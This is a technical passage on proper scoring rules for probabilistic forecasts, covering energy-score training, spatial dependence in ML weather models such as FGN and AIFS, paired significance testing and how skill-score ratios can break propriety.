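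Training on the energy score is slower. On the shallow water problem, an epoch (one pass through the training data) took almost three times as long for the dropout version as for ordinary dropout, and about 1.4 times as long for the normal version. Using more samples in training barely helped. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the dropout version scored 0.620 with three samples and 0.619 with 20. Starting from a trained deterministic network cut the number of epochs from 151 to 46 and improved the score slightly, to 0.613.

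A model trained with the energy score can also learn a distribution with several separate peaks. In *Learning Probabilistic Filters with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, Bach, Baptista and colleagues (2026) estimated the hidden state of a chaotic system from noisy measurements that could not distinguish a state v from 1 − v, so the correct distribution had two peaks. They trained two otherwise identical networks on simulated data, one with the energy score and one with an error measure for the mean. Only the network trained with the energy score reproduced both peaks found in a reference calculation with a million samples.

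### Interval and energy scores side by side

*Geometry-Aware Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Operator Learning* leaves a trained deterministic network unchanged and fits a Gaussian process to its errors. The process takes the network's internal features as inputs, so its predicted uncertainty can be larger where the network tends to be wrong. The study compares this correction with six other methods on five problems. The next table shows the results for air pressure on car surfaces.

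| Method | Relative error of the mean | 95% interval score | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process correction | 8.5% | 28.8 | 224 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 7.7% | 30.3 | 195 |
| Random changes to the input | 8.6% | 50.8 | 225 |
| Dropout, trained on the energy score | 13.8% | 51.1 | 337 |
| Ordinary dropout | 9.0% | 68.0 | 268 |
| Laplace approximation | 8.6% | 73.5 | 271 |
| Gaussian processes in several layers | 13.1% | 96.2 | 397 |

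On one of the five problems, the two scores give different best methods. The Gaussian process correction has the best interval score, but its lead is less than one standard deviation of its own results over repeated runs. The ensemble leads on the energy score by 13%, partly because its mean is more accurate. On the other four problems, the ensemble is best on both scores.

The reason the two dropout methods rank differently under the two scores is clearer. Dropout trained on the energy score had a mean error 52% larger than ordinary dropout's and an energy score 26% worse, but its interval score was 25% better. Ordinary dropout is overconfident, and when a value falls outside the 95% interval, the interval score adds a penalty of 40 times its distance from the nearest limit. Ordinary dropout is the better choice unless the user relies on the interval limits more than on the accuracy of the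 predicted field.

Training on the energy score gave a worse mean prediction than the deterministic network's on all five problems. Bülte and colleagues found the opposite for porous flow. The two studies used different networks and different amounts of data (400 or 500 training examples here, and a dataset of 10,000 in theirs), so neither result shows whether training on the energy score improves the mean in general.

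The energy scores in this study also provide little information about dependence between nodes. If the 50 sampled solutions come from separate normal distributions at each node, correlations in the Gaussian process do not affect the score.

### Weather models trained on pointwise scores

*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) gives the most surprising evidence about dependence. It describes FGN, a global weather model that Google DeepMind trained without any joint score. The training score is the fair CRPS at each location, for each variable and altitude, with two ensemble members. The paper compares FGN with GenCast, an earlier model that learns the joint distribution directly, using 56-member forecasts for 2023.

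FGN's CRPS was better for 99.9% of the combinations of variable, altitude and lead time, and 6.5% better on average. Alet and colleagues checked dependence by averaging each forecast field over regions 120 to 3,828 km wide and computing the CRPS of the averages. FGN was 8.7% better for these averages, 7.5% better for regional maxima, and 4.8% better for wind speed computed from separate forecasts of the eastward and northward wind.

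The CRPS of regional averages is a sensitive test. With 100 cells, if function A is true and a forecaster predicts B, the expected CRPS of the domain average is 32% higher than for the correct forecast, compared with 15% for the expected energy score.

Since the pointwise CRPS ignores dependence, Alet and colleagues suggest that the network's design explains FGN's success. At each forecast step, only 32 random numbers generate all the variation in an output of 87 million values, and every location shares them. Such a network can easily produce something like function A, but not B. But the design does not guarantee the correct dependence. Some humidity forecasts contain a faint honeycomb pattern that matches the network's internal mesh, possibly because 32 numbers are too few.

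Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026), in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models to scale-aware scoring*, tested the effect of the training score itself. They trained the same model, at a resolution of about 1°, in three ways:

- with a nearly fair CRPS at each point;
- with the energy score of the whole field;
- with energy scores of small neighbourhoods, plus a tenth of the global energy score.

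The neighbourhood scores alone might not be strictly proper, because they do not cover dependence between distant places. Adding the global score solves this.

Outside the tropics, the three models had practically the same skill in 2022. In the tropics, the model using the neighbourhood version was best, and the one using the global energy score was somewhat worse than the others. The results were similar whether the evaluation used the CRPS or either energy score.

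Lang and colleagues then compared twelve training scores in smaller models by their *power spectra*, which show how much a field varies at each length scale. The pointwise CRPS and the global energy score both controlled small-scale variation poorly, and the energy score had no visible advantage. This agrees with the earlier calculation for paired cells. Scores that treat different length scales separately gave more realistic fields, and the weight on each scale mattered at least as much as the type of score. The low resolution and short training limit how far these results apply to larger models.

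Several recent models therefore add a term for spatial structure:

- The operational AIFS ensemble of the European weather centre ECMWF uses the method of *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model with proper score* (2025), which separates each field into coarse and fine parts and applies the CRPS to each.
- ATLAS, the model in *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting*, adds the CRPS of the magnitude of each spectral coefficient. A coefficient measures one wave pattern across the globe, but its magnitude does not depend on where the crests are.
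- *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026), from November, adds the energy score of each coefficient as a pair of numbers. This also penalises waves in the wrong position.
- *DLESyM-Ocean* uses energy scores of overlapping 3×3 patches, because coastlines make wave patterns awkward for the ocean.

Each added term is proper, but these combinations do not assess the full joint distribution. For example, two forecasts can have the same distribution for every coefficient and every pointwise value but differ in how the coefficients vary together.

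A more direct check is to remove a forecast's dependence and score it again. *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?* (2026) shuffles the ensemble members separately at each weather station. This removes the correlations between stations but keeps the same values at each station, so the CRPS does not change. *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds* (2026) does the equivalent for Gaussian forecasts by replacing the correlation matrix with the identity.

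If A is both the truth and the forecast, shuffling a large ensemble raises the expected energy score from 0.564 to about 0.647. If shuffling makes no difference, either the forecast has no useful dependence or the score is too insensitive to show it. Both studies therefore also use the variogram score. Shuffling would not change the average score of the normal version of the probabilistic neural operator, because its samples are already independent around the mean.

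### Testing a difference between two forecasters

Pairing two forecasters' scores by test function, as in the procedure above, removes most of the variation caused by some outcomes being harder to predict than others. When A is true, the exact scores of forecasts A and B each have a standard deviation of about 0.40, while their difference has a standard deviation of 0.018. If the evaluator scored the two forecasts on separate sets of outcomes, each set would need about 190 outcomes for the difference in mean scores to reach twice its standard error.

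If the paired differences are independent, the standard error of their mean d̄ is their standard deviation divided by √N. Differences on consecutive days are usually correlated, and the Diebold–Mariano test then uses

Var(d̄) ≈ (1/N) [γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γ_L)],

where γ_k is the covariance between differences k days apart. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 after one day, 0.25 after two, and so on. The variance is then three times as large as the independent formula implies, and a year of daily forecasts contains about as much information as 122 independent ones.

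The evaluator must choose the largest lag, L. Daily forecasts issued h days ahead have overlapping forecast periods, which can produce correlation up to lag h − 1 even for ideal forecasts. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) adds four days to h − 1 because weather patterns persist, so L = 13 for ten-day forecasts.

Grid points are not independent replicates. With 100 test functions on a 128×128 grid, an evaluator has 1.6 million pointwise score differences but only 100 outcomes. If the differences are constant across each function, as they can be under A, treating the points as independent makes the standard error 128 times too small. A mean difference of 1/64 of the true standard error would then look significant. The evaluator should first average the differences over the grid for each test function, then compute the standard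 error from the 100 averages.

Results also vary between training runs. Bülte and colleagues report standard deviations across ten runs on the same test set. These help show whether a training method is reliably better on those test functions, but not whether it would also be better on new ones. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the normal version leads the dropout version by more than six standard errors, based on the variation between runs. To judge whether that lead would hold on new functions, an evaluator needs the paired differences between the two versions for each test function.

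Weather studies often test hundreds of combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. With 1,000 tests at the 5% level, about 50 would appear significant even if the two models were equally good. Such false positives cannot account for FGN's result, but they could explain a result in which a new model is significantly better on only a few combinations.

### Why skill scores can reward dishonest forecasts

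If a perfect forecast scores 0, the skill score relative to a reference, usually the historical distribution, is

skill = 1 − (average score of the forecast) / (average score of the reference).

A skill of 1 is perfect, and 0 means no improvement over the reference method. For example, the dropout version from Bülte and colleagues has an energy skill of 0.30 relative to the normal version for porous flow, and −0.02 for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation.

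The ratio can break propriety because the reference's score also depends on the outcome. Dividing by it gives less weight to outcomes that the reference predicts badly. Suppose tomorrow will be either 1 °C or 4 °C warmer than normal, with equal probability, and the reference always predicts the normal temperature. Its CRPS will be 1 or 4. A forecaster who gives probability p to the warmer outcome has a CRPS of 3p² if the cooler one occurs and 3(1 − p)² if the warmer one does. The expected ratio is

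½ × 3p²/1 + ½ × 3(1 − p)²/4.

| Stated probability of the warmer outcome | Expected CRPS | Expected skill |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the truth) | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 20% | 1.02 | 0.70 |

The forecaster gets the best expected skill by stating 20%, because errors on the warmer day count a quarter as much. The incentive weakens when the evaluator averages both scores over many days before dividing, since a single outcome then has little effect on the denominator. With ten such days, the best stated probability is 47%, and with 100 it is 49.7%. Gneiting and Raftery credit Murphy with proving in 1973 that the benefit vanishes in the long run for yes-or-no forecasts, and suggest similar arguments may apply to other scores.

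Evaluators should therefore never average daily skill scores. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026), which builds ensembles from deterministic weather models, instead takes the ratio of average CRPS values, with the years 1990–2019 as the reference. On a fixed test set with a single reference, this ratio ranks forecasters in the same order as their average scores.

Gneiting and Raftery note that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of forecast situations. When forecasters have worked on different test sets, a skill score corrects only roughly for differences in difficulty by dividing by a reference score, because one season can be harder for the reference but not for a good model.
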